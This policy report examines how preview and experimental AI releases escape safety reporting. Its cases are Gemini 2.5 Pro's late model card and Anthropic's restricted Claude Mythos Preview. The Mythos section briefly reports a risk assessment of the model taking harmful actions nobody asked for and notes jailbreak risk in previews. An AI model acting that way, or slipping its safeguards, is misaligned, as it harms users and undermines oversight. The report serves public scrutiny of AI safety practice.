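# Safety obligations for preview and experimental AI model releases

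## What a preview release is and what a regulator can ask of it

A preview release is an AI model that a developer offers to people outside the company and labels as not final, using a term such as "preview", "experimental", "beta" or "research preview". The practice comes from ordinary software, where companies release test versions to find faults before they commit to supporting a product. The next stage is normally general availability, when the developer declares the product finished and supports it on ordinary terms. The best-known AI preview is ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public on November 30, 2022 as a free research preview to collect feedback on its strengths and weaknesses.

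Developers have used labels such as "preview" and "experimental" both to delay publishing safety documents and to limit who gets a model. It is hard to base a rule on such a label because it can mean at least four things: that the model is less tested than a finished one, that it has fewer users, that it comes without a service guarantee, or that the developer may change it without notice. If testing is incomplete, a regulator would want to know which tests the developer ran and which remain. If access is limited, it would be useful to ask how the developer chose the users and what it does when one of them misuses the model. A missing service guarantee mostly concerns paying customers and probably needs no safety rule. If the model can change without notice, a safety report on last month's version may not describe the one people are using today.

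### Status and access

Much of the confusion arises because "preview" can describe both how finished a model is and who has access to it. Access can range from a few outside evaluators to selected partners, paying customers, and finally everyone.

Google's experimental Gemini models are at the unfinished end of the status scale. In older documentation for programmers, Google reserved the right to swap one experimental model for another without notice, and did not guarantee that any would become a stable product. It said it released them to gather feedback, get updates to developers quickly and "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google". The generally available models in Foundry, Microsoft's catalog of AI models, are at the finished end. Microsoft fixes their weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behavior) and normally sets a retirement date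 18 months after launch.

Access to preview releases varies widely. Google Cloud's "early access" stage admits only invited testers and may require them to keep what they see confidential, while ChatGPT was released as a preview to the general public in 2022.

How finished a model is does not always determine who can use it. OpenAI described ChatGPT as unfinished but opened it to the public, and Google likewise offered its experimental Gemini models to all users. A model can also be restricted without being a preview. An August 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* introduced two tiers of Daybreak, a cybersecurity service, for "approved defenders" only. OpenAI marks its preview models with the word "preview", and none of the model names in that entry contains it. The Daybreak release is an example of restricted access, meaning a release open only to users whom the developer or a government has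 selected, whatever the label. In some places, a model's status does determine who gets it. For example, Microsoft does not deliver preview models to its cloud for US government customers.

Access also depends on more than permission. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which is whether a developer makes part of a system available, from access, which includes the money, hardware and skill people need to use it. It argues that the number of people able to use a system affects how well anyone can manage harmful uses, and that an easy interface brings in malicious users with little technical skill along with everyone else. Price also affects how many people can use a system. According to *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*, when Google moved the model into a paid public preview, it kept the experimental version available for free with lower usage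 limits, so the model carried both labels at once.

For a regulator worried about harm to the public, a model's status helps indicate how likely it is to have undiscovered faults, and its level of access helps indicate how many people will encounter them. Breadth of access is an imperfect measure of danger, since a single capable user can do a lot of damage. But releasing an unfinished model to twenty vetted testers poses a different problem from releasing it in a free app, and the word "preview" covers both.

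### From internal use to retirement

A model usually begins in internal use, when only the developer's staff and systems work with it. The developer may then give it to outside evaluators, who test it for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and to selected partners, in a stage companies call early access, alpha or private preview. Public preview and general availability follow. Developers skip stages freely. When a model legally counts as released depends on statutory definitions, which differ between the European Union, California and New York.

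The names of release stages used to give some indication of who had access. Google Cloud had four stages: early access and alpha, which customers typically joined by invitation, then beta, which was open to broader testing, and finally general availability. In October 2020 it reduced these to preview and general availability (*And then there were two*, 2020). This was simpler for customers, but they can no longer tell from "preview" alone whether fifty people or a million are using a product. A stage's name can also change when the stage itself does not. In July 2026 Google renamed Gemini Alpha, a program that gives business customers early features in its office software, to Gemini Beta. Google said in *Gemini Alpha is now Gemini Beta* (2026) that the new name better matched the scale and quality of the features, called it "solely a branding change" and left the terms of service unchanged.

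Every model in Microsoft's catalog belongs to one of five stages. The first two are preview and general availability. The third, "legacy", is optional and means that newer models exist and customers should plan to move to them. A "deprecated" model still works for existing customers but takes no new ones, and a "retired" model no longer responds to requests. Microsoft typically deprecates a generally available model 12 months after launch and retires it at 18 months.

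Microsoft launches each preview with an earliest retirement date, typically about 90 days away, which it sometimes extends. It then moves customers to a newer preview or to the finished model, whether or not they want to move. In rare cases, it removes the preview without a replacement. Several previews can come out before a finished version does, and sometimes no finished version appears. OpenAI told developers in 2025 that it would remove GPT-4.5 Preview from its API on July 14. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had never offered a full version there. Individual ChatGPT users could still choose the model after that date.

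### What the label changes in the contract

The clearest effects of a preview label are contractual. Google Cloud applies one set of terms to anything labelled "Early Access", "Alpha", "Beta", "Preview", "Experimental" or similar. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) treat alpha, preview, early access and beta products alike. Microsoft has a general clause on previews and adds stricter terms for some kinds. The protections at stake include a service level agreement, which is a promise about how reliably a service will run, and an indemnity, which is a promise to cover a customer's costs if somebody else sues, for example over copyright. The three companies offer the following for a preview.

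| | Google Cloud | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None | None ("with all faults") | None |
| Service and support | No service level agreement; no technical support unless Google states otherwise | No service level agreement by default; possibly no support | No promise of uninterrupted or error-free service |
| Indemnity | None | No copyright protection for early access previews | None |
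| Notice of withdrawal | None required | None under the license; at least 30 days under the model documentation | As little as two weeks |
| Use in production | Test environments only, with a growing list of exceptions | Not intended for generative AI previews | Offered for testing and evaluation |

Customers of finished models get much longer to adapt. Microsoft gives them at least 60 days' notice before retirement, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page sets a minimum of six months, or three for specialized variants. Both companies reserve the right to move faster when a model has a safety or compliance problem, so neither needs a preview label to pull a dangerous model quickly.

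Google also caps its liability for a preview at $25,000 or the ordinary limit in the customer's agreement, whichever is lower. The exceptions include fraud and death or injury caused by negligence. Google advises customers not to put personal data into previews unless its documentation says otherwise. OpenAI lets business customers end their agreement when an update materially reduces what a service can do, but that right doesn't cover beta features.

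The rule on production use, meaning use in a live product rather than a test, has changed the most. The September 18, 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* barred customers from using generative AI previews for commercial or production purposes and from showing the output to third parties. The current version keeps those restrictions as the default but lifts them on Google Cloud's main platform for building AI agents, both for a list of models that includes Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro and for paid generative AI previews as a class. Google's documentation for the separate Gemini programming interface goes further, describing a preview as a model that "may be used for production".

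The exclusion of warranties and the $25,000 limit still apply to the exempted models on Google Cloud. A company can therefore build a commercial product on a preview and offer it to its own customers with only the legal protection given to testers. The ban on production use was the one contract term that limited exposure to an unfinished model, and Google relaxed it without restoring the protections that customers of a finished product receive. There is a commercial case for this, since customers want the newest model and many will accept the risk, but it weakens the argument that a preview needs less scrutiny because people are only trying it out.

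A model can also work like a preview without being called one, and a rule that applied only to products with "preview" in the name would not cover it. For example, OpenAI offers programmers "chat-latest", a name that points to the newest model available to paying ChatGPT users. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Changelog* recommended other models for production and warned that the company would regularly update the model behind that name.

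Most of these clauses divide commercial risk between a developer and its customer, but one from Microsoft comes closer to addressing safety. Microsoft warns that preview models in its catalog may carry "higher risks of producing potentially harmful content" and may be easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards). It makes customers responsible for reading the model card and adding suitable protections, such as content filters.

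Most disputes about previews center on the system card, which some developers call a model card. It is the developer's published report on a model's capabilities, safety tests, limits and safeguards, and often the only public account of what the developer checked before release. Microsoft's clause works only if the card exists by the time customers start using the model, and in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental without one.

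A contract also has limits as a safety instrument. Someone defrauded by a scammer using a preview model never agreed to take the model "as is". Companies also cannot use their terms to override public law. OpenAI disclaims warranties only as far as the law allows, and Google's limit does not apply where the law forbids it. Legislators can attach duties to a preview regardless of its terms of service.

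### Four questions about any provisional product

Other industries released products early before AI developers did. Drugs, diagnostic tests, aircraft and driver-assistance software have all reached users before the usual evidence was complete, some under a provisional authorization, which is permission to sell or use a product while that evidence is incomplete. These arrangements differ widely and can be compared using four questions.

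The first is the evidence threshold, which is what the developer must show before people outside the company may use the product. The preview clauses of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set no such threshold. A developer may still test a preview thoroughly, but its customers have no contractual right to testing or its results.

Microsoft's warning about harmful content is specific enough to act on, but it goes to the business that signs up for the model, and the people who use that business's app may never see it. Microsoft requires customers who build on previews of its calling and messaging service to tell their own users, prominently, that they cannot reach emergency services through the service, but its clause on preview models has no similar requirement to warn users.

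The third question concerns the developer's duties after release: monitoring the product, reporting incidents, correcting faults and withdrawing the product if necessary. In medicine, these duties often include collecting confirmatory evidence to test the early judgment. Microsoft's preview terms allow it to store customers' inputs to generative AI previews and the models' outputs so that it can look for abuse, and its staff may review material that automated systems flag. Customers may report unexpected behavior through ordinary customer support. All of this could serve as monitoring, but the terms permit Microsoft to do it without obliging it to publish or report what it finds.

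Finally, the exit rule ends provisional status by full approval, expiry or withdrawal. Google Cloud's previews last about six months on average, and Microsoft's typically start with a minimum of about 90 days, but none of the three companies commits to a deadline for finishing or withdrawing a preview.

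## Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental and the missing safety report

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, the first model of a new generation, without a system card. In *Gemini 2.5*, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025), the chief technology officer of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called the model an "experimental version" and, in the same sentence, "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks".

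At first only developers and paying subscribers could use the model, according to Android Authority (2025). On March 29 Google opened it to everyone with the Gemini app, saying on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, dates free access to March 25. Google had not published an account of the model's safety tests by either date.

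On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because it was an "experimental" release, and that the company had already run safety tests. Doshi said Google releases a model in a limited way, collects feedback, improves the model, and publishes a card when it launches the production version. This was apparently a general policy. Gülen (2025) reported in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google, unlike its rivals, published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. But five days before Doshi spoke, Google had released the model to every user of a free app, which is not a limited release in any ordinary sense.

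### What the card contained

Google published a model card on April 16, 22 days after the release, for a model it now called Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. The model had not changed. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports benchmark scores from the March version, whose technical name still contained "exp" for experimental. In a footnote to the May revision, Google explained that the model it had previously called the preview was Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. The model therefore went from needing no card to having one when Google relabeled it.

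The card has seven numbered pages, although press reports gave six or eight. Most of it covers the model's design, training data, hardware and benchmark scores. The safety results are five automated scores, each comparing the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. The new model broke Google's content rules less often, by 3.6% for text, 2.1% across languages and 4.2% for questions about images. It also improved by 5.7% on the tone of its refusals and by 12.6% on following instructions while staying safe. Because Google gave only the changes, readers could not tell how often either model broke the rules.

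Google also listed tests without reporting their results. These included human red teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave, and evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for abilities that could cause severe harm. It did not mention any outside testers. The main safety limitations it acknowledged were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy". The card did not show whether the model would help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

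On April 28, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included the missing Frontier Safety results. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), revised again on May 9, explains how these tests work. Google defines a "critical capability level" for each type of danger, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It sets an alert threshold well below that level as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it passed the alert threshold for one that concerns cyberattacks. A model that reached this critical level could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Google thought that revisions in the next few months might reach it, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards.

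The first model card did not mention this, the most important safety finding about the model. The other results were more reassuring but incomplete. In biology, the model often gave more detailed answers than its predecessors but did not consistently get a user through the hardest steps. Google ran no open-ended tests of its own on chemical weapons information. Outside testers covered chemistry, but Google published only its internal results.

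The May revision also covered a new version of the preview, for which Google reran only the automated content tests, some of the cybersecurity tests and a check on child safety. For biology, AI research and deception, it reasoned that the new version was unlikely to be dangerous because the March version had not reached an alert threshold. This reasoning is sensible when two versions are similar, but a developer that updates a preview every few weeks could end up with a card that mostly describes earlier models.

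The automated scores for the same March model also changed. The improvement in following instructions fell from 12.6% to 4.3%, and the improvement on images fell from 4.2% to 0.8%. Google had since changed its tests and warned that the new figures were not directly comparable with the old ones. This makes the five scores in the April card look even less informative than they did at the time.

### What Google had promised

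Critics accused Google of breaking three sets of voluntary commitments. In July 2023, Google accepted the first at the White House, which published it as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Google also agreed to follow the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, issued in October 2023. In May 2024, Google and 15 other companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

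| | White House, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | "The most advanced AI systems" | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models |
| What triggers the duty | "All new significant model public releases" | "All new significant releases" | Risk assessment "before deploying"; no trigger for public reporting |
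| Definition of release or deployment | None | None | None |
| Deadline for publishing | None | None | None |
| Outside testing | Commitment to external red teaming | Companies should use independent external tests | Companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" |

In its ordinary meaning, a "public release" includes an experimental one. "Public" describes who can get the model, and by March 29 anyone with the app could. Nothing in the White House text exempts unfinished products. The model was also almost certainly powerful enough to be covered. It trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one test of software engineering (63.8% to 70.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on one of factual accuracy (52.9% to 62.5%), but the text covers models that are more powerful overall, and Google was advertising its own as the leader.

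The G7 code is broader, since it covers "releases" without requiring that they be public, and companies should apply its actions at every stage of a system's life. Under the code, companies should provide the results of red teaming that tests a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". Google could use that phrase to argue that an experimental model is still in development, but that argument is hard to make about a model in a free consumer app.

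Google's better defense is that none of the three texts sets a deadline. Read literally, they allowed it to publish a report three weeks late, or perhaps three months late. But their purpose suggests that a report should be available by the time a model is released. The White House text bases the reporting commitment on the idea that users should understand the limitations of the systems they use, and a report that arrives weeks after people start using a model does not help them much. It also includes publishing test results in a company's duty to ensure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public". This timing is a reasonable inference, but the companies did not promise a date.

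The first card's contents are harder to defend than its timing. Under the White House commitments, reports should include safety evaluations (including those for dangerous capabilities, where a company can responsibly disclose them), adversarial testing results, and a discussion of effects such as bias. The April 16 card included no dangerous-capability or red-teaming results and did not discuss bias. Google probably didn't consider the dangerous-capability results too sensitive to publish, because it published them 12 days later.

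Paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments also asks companies to explain how outsiders, including governments, are involved in assessing risks. This request does not depend on a release or a deployment, so the "experimental" label has little bearing on it. A neighboring paragraph lets companies withhold commercially sensitive information, but paragraph VIII does not. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Google did not answer direct questions about whether the British and American governments' AI testing institutes had examined the model. The longer card mentioned only unnamed "third-party external testers".

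In August Google told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK AI Security Institute, and that the UK institute had received the model only after the March 25 release. The late handover did not clearly breach the commitments, which call for outside evaluations only "as appropriate" and define a company's home government by where it is headquartered, which in Google's case is the United States. Google's clearest departure from the commitments was probably that it took five months to name the testers, and then named them to a journalist rather than in the model card.

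### Google's reply and the critics' case

Google denied breaking any promise. On April 2 a spokesperson said the company had completed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release and that a report was "forthcoming". Assurance evaluations are checks by staff outside the team that built the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that, after the card appeared, Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had reneged on its commitments. The company also promised a fuller technical report when the model family became generally available. In August it said its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". That statement does little to support the claim about testing before release, given when the UK institute received the model.

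If Google had finished its tests by March 25, publishing the results that day should not have been difficult. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw two possible explanations for the late and thin model card. Google might have released the model before it finished testing, which would be a safety failure, or it might have withheld finished results until the model reached all its users, which would be a transparency failure.

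Google's documents do not establish whether it completed the Frontier Safety evaluations before the March release. The April 2 statement did not list them among Google's completed tests. The April card described them as "held prior to release", but that card was nominally for the preview, so the phrase could refer to the April release rather than the March one. The May version omits "prior to release" from that sentence, which may be only an edit. Google also wrote in May that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. It gave no dates for its dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

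Within days of the launch, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, had argued that when companies regulate themselves, outsiders can check their conduct only through what they publish, so a missing model card leaves the public unable to tell whether a developer has been careful. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. Google was offering a model it described as better than theirs, with no public information on whether it carried the same risk.

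A cross-party group of British politicians joined the dispute in August by signing an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. The press reported 60 signatories, but the published version, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), lists 63. The signatories argued that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not release Google from its obligations, and that once anyone on the internet can use a model, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and disclose who outside the company tested each model and when.

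The letter somewhat understates what Google had published by then, because it describes a "minimal" card and omits the longer versions with the dangerous-capability results. Its complaint about outside testers still applied to those versions, and its three requests address real gaps in the commitments. Much of the argument would not have arisen if the Seoul text had defined "deploying" and set a deadline.

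Government testing may since have eased part of the problem. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that let the US government test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials wanted to understand the models' security implications before they reached the market. Such tests could catch a dangerous model early, but they do not by themselves produce a public report.

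### Deep Research and other late reports

A month earlier, in February 2025, OpenAI had launched Deep Research, an AI research tool, without a safety report. It published one 22 days later, by TIME's count, the same delay as for Google's first card. OpenAI said it had carried out "rigorous safety testing" before the launch, as Google later said of its own model, and gave Transformer some information about that testing on request. The main difference is that OpenAI published reports on the same day as its later major launches, including GPT-5, while Google defended its delay as a policy for experimental models.

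Developers can also use other classifications to exclude a model from a reporting commitment. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", even though the company promoted it as more capable than GPT-4o, which had been through a safety evaluation. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) compared Google's first model card to the one for Meta's Llama 4, which safety researchers had criticized as brief and lacking detail. In late August, xAI had still not released a safety report for Grok 4, more than a month after launching it.

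Google's own record casts doubt on its explanation. If model cards normally arrive with the finished product, Gemini 2.0 Flash should have had one when it became generally available, which was in early February 2025 according to Promptfoo's *Gemini 2.0 Flash* (2025). Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) is dated April 15, about ten weeks later and one day before the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reports that the finished model broke content rules on images slightly more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 1.5%, though violations remained rare overall. Businesses could build on the model for those ten weeks without access to this result. Google thus published a card faster for an unfinished model than for a finished one, which suggests that slow publishing explains more of the delay than the "experimental" label does.

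After the May version, Google released another upgraded preview and said it would become the generally available model within a couple of weeks. The fuller technical report on Gemini 2.5 came out in late June, about three months after the first release. Google had kept its promise to publish a full report after general availability, but by then it had released three versions of the model under experimental or preview labels.

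### Gemini 3 Pro Preview

The promise applies only if a model reaches general availability. Google offered programmers its next-generation model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, through the Gemini API and AI Studio. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, Google announced that it would discontinue the model on both services on March 9, 2026, and told customers to move to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It offered them no generally available version of Gemini 3 Pro on either service.

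One developer pointed out on Google's forum that the company announced the shutdown on February 26 with 11 days' notice, although it had promised at least two weeks for previews in its documentation. Google planned to switch its "latest" alias, which works much like OpenAI's "chat-latest", to the new model three days before the shutdown.

Several developers complained that the replacement behaved differently. Some found it worse for fiction, one found it worse in Japanese, and others could not get it to respond. These forum complaints are not a fair sample of users, but they show why a safety report on one preview cannot simply stand in for a report on the next.

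If a reporting duty began only at general availability, it would never have begun for the customers of these two services. Their knowledge of the model's safety would have depended on what Google chose to publish during the preview. Google's policy of publishing one full technical report per model family has the same problem, because a family whose models never left preview would never be due a report. A legal duty that began at general availability would also give developers a reason to keep models in preview. The commercial cost of doing so is now fairly small, because Google lets customers use many of its previews in live products.

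A duty that begins when the public gets access would avoid this, and it would not require anyone to decide whether a model is finished. A short delay could be justified, since a strict same-day rule might push staff to rush their tests, but a long delay would make the report less useful. Google released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days in 2026 (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). If the full report on the first had come three months after release, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would have arrived at about the same time as the fourth model.

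## Claude Mythos Preview and access limited to selected partners

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It offered the model only to organizations it had chosen, through a cybersecurity program called Project Glasswing, and published a detailed system card the same day. By contrast, Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to everyone and published a thin model card weeks later.

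Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes Claude Mythos Preview as a "gated research preview". ChatGPT was also released as a research preview, so only the word "gated" marked this release as different.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic was worried about the model's ability to find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If attackers had the same tool, they could exploit such flaws before anyone fixed them.

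The test results support the claim that the model was a large improvement. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic reported a score of 83% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software, against 67% for its previous best model. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours, which no other model had done. The testers limited their conclusion to small networks with weak defenses, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

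Anthropic noted in a footnote that its decision to hold the model back did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks, and it judged those risks to be low. Its own rules therefore did not require the most important decision about this release, and the company could reverse that decision without breaking any promise.

### Who received it and on what terms

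Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. On June 2 it announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries, and said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that each would have to meet its security requirements first. It declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

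Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay for usage. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

In its public documents, Anthropic asked little of partners in return for access. Partners would share information and best practices with one another "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and the fixed flaws it could disclose. The partners' contracts are private and may have required more. Babu (2026) reported in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that the contracts contained confidentiality protections, which partners had requested partly because they feared that attackers would target them. In May, Anthropic loosened these protections so that partners could share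 findings with other companies, regulators, the press or the public, but did not require them to.

Anthropic did some of the monitoring itself, using automated detectors for clearly prohibited work, such as developing computer worms, and for both high-risk and routine security research. It did not block flagged requests, so that trusted defenders could work freely. For models on general release, it planned to block the prohibited uses and many of the high-risk ones.

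### What Anthropic published and what it kept private

The system card runs to more than 240 pages, compared with seven for Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was the first card Anthropic had published for a model that it was not making generally available. The card covers dangerous capabilities, the model's behavior in safety tests and the work of outside testers, including the research groups METR and Epoch AI. It also includes results on political bias and child safety, though Anthropic considered these less relevant with so few users.

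Anthropic also published a risk report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on whether the model might take harmful actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors were dangerous at the model's current level of ability, but said the same rigor would not be good enough for more capable models.

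Anthropic withheld the details of most flaws because publishing them before a fix would help attackers. It did not publicly explain the research advances behind the model's jump in ability, although it gave outside reviewers more detail. It also redacted parts of the risk report for security or commercial reasons. Its technical staff could read the full text, and it said it would show it to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate.

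Anthropic's risk report also leaves out risks from use outside the company, because so few outsiders had the model. So a developer that shares a model with only a few partners can end up examining the partners' use less closely, even if it publishes hundreds of pages about the model.

Anthropic published the documents on the day of the announcement, but many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If the law had required a report at the first outside use, Anthropic would have been late. If it had required one only when the public got access, Google would have had to report its release, but Anthropic would not. A rule based on public access alone would miss a model that its developer considers too dangerous for the public.

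### What the restricted period produced

Anthropic published its first results on May 22, well within the 90 days, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

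More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) uses a public dashboard to track what it finds with Mythos Preview and its other models. The May figures below come from the update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which quotes the dashboard.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
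| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without independent review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic also keeps a ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck, a security company, reviewed the ledger in November and was scathing. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that a further 4,866 had gone to maintainers (the people who look after open-source projects) and 193 were still waiting. The remaining entries were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

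VulnCheck and Anthropic's dashboard give nearly the same number of flaws reported to maintainers, but Anthropic's count of fixed flaws is almost three times as high. Some of the difference may come from delays in updating the ledger. Even by Anthropic's count, only about 12% of the reported flaws had a known fix. VulnCheck also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, which is too harsh a test because nobody had checked most of those findings or reported them to a maintainer.

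The rate is low partly because many of the reports are recent. Anthropic had added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries since early September, and many maintainers had probably not had time to respond. But in September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already counted 2,096 reported flaws without a fix. Over the next two months, the number of fixes in the whole ledger rose by only 15.

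The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Anthropic says outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That figure overstates how many findings were useful, because it includes real bugs that others had already reported or that maintainers may never fix. It also excludes the reports Anthropic sent without independent review. Of 34 reports from Anthropic about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainer found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. VulnCheck listed the other nine as awaiting assessment. One project is a small sample, but this result is much worse than the 94.2% rate would suggest.

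However, these figures provide little information about the partners. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own product and quietly fixes never appears there. The best public evidence is therefore about Anthropic's own scanning, and the public can see little of the partners' work, which restricted access was mainly meant to support.

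There are too few people to check and fix the flaws being found. Anthropic said in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Holding back a model helps defenders only if they can fix flaws before its wider release.

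### Access by people outside the partner list

The restriction apparently failed on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. The report relied on documents and one unnamed person, but screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Citing Bloomberg, Fortune (2026) wrote that one member of the group worked as a third-party contractor for Anthropic and that the group still had access.

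Anthropic said it was investigating a report that a group had gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says the company had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

This was still far less exposure than a public launch would have brought. But a partner list only controls which organizations get permission, and each has employees, contractors and suppliers. The risk of a leak probably grew when Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organizations to about 200. Its decision not to block risky cybersecurity requests also depended on knowing who was making them. Detectors for harmful requests may miss an unauthorized person who makes only harmless ones. A developer that relies on restricted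 access therefore needs to check both who is using the model and how.

### Whether a developer should choose who gets access

Restricted access protects some people before others, and here Anthropic, a private company, decided the order. Apple and JPMorganChase had Claude Mythos Preview by April, but Anthropic acknowledged in June that its first group of partners had not represented power, water and healthcare well. It defends its choices by pointing to how many people depend on each partner. For most of the organizations it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

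That is a good reason to start with the companies that make operating systems and browsers, since their fixes protect everyone who uses the software, but a weaker reason to include a single large bank. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much commercial ties influenced the list. Anthropic discussed the model with US officials but chose the partners itself. It has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be better suited to run this kind of work. In June the US government took its own action on two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

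A second objection is that outsiders cannot check the claims used to justify the restriction. In April, VulnCheck looked for public records of the thousands of flaws Anthropic had announced. It found 40 credited to Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly credited to Glasswing. Anthropic replies that publishing unfixed flaws would endanger users, and that the industry normally waits 90 days after finding a flaw before disclosing it.

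As a partial substitute, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding in the ledger. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but when Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match, so the company cannot rewrite a finding afterwards. The hash does not show that the flaw is real or serious, and the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records. Independent testing is better evidence for the most important claim, how capable the model is. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

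VulnCheck also doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic suggested. By November it had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This is weak evidence either way, because a program that helps defenders fix flaws first should also lead to few attacks.

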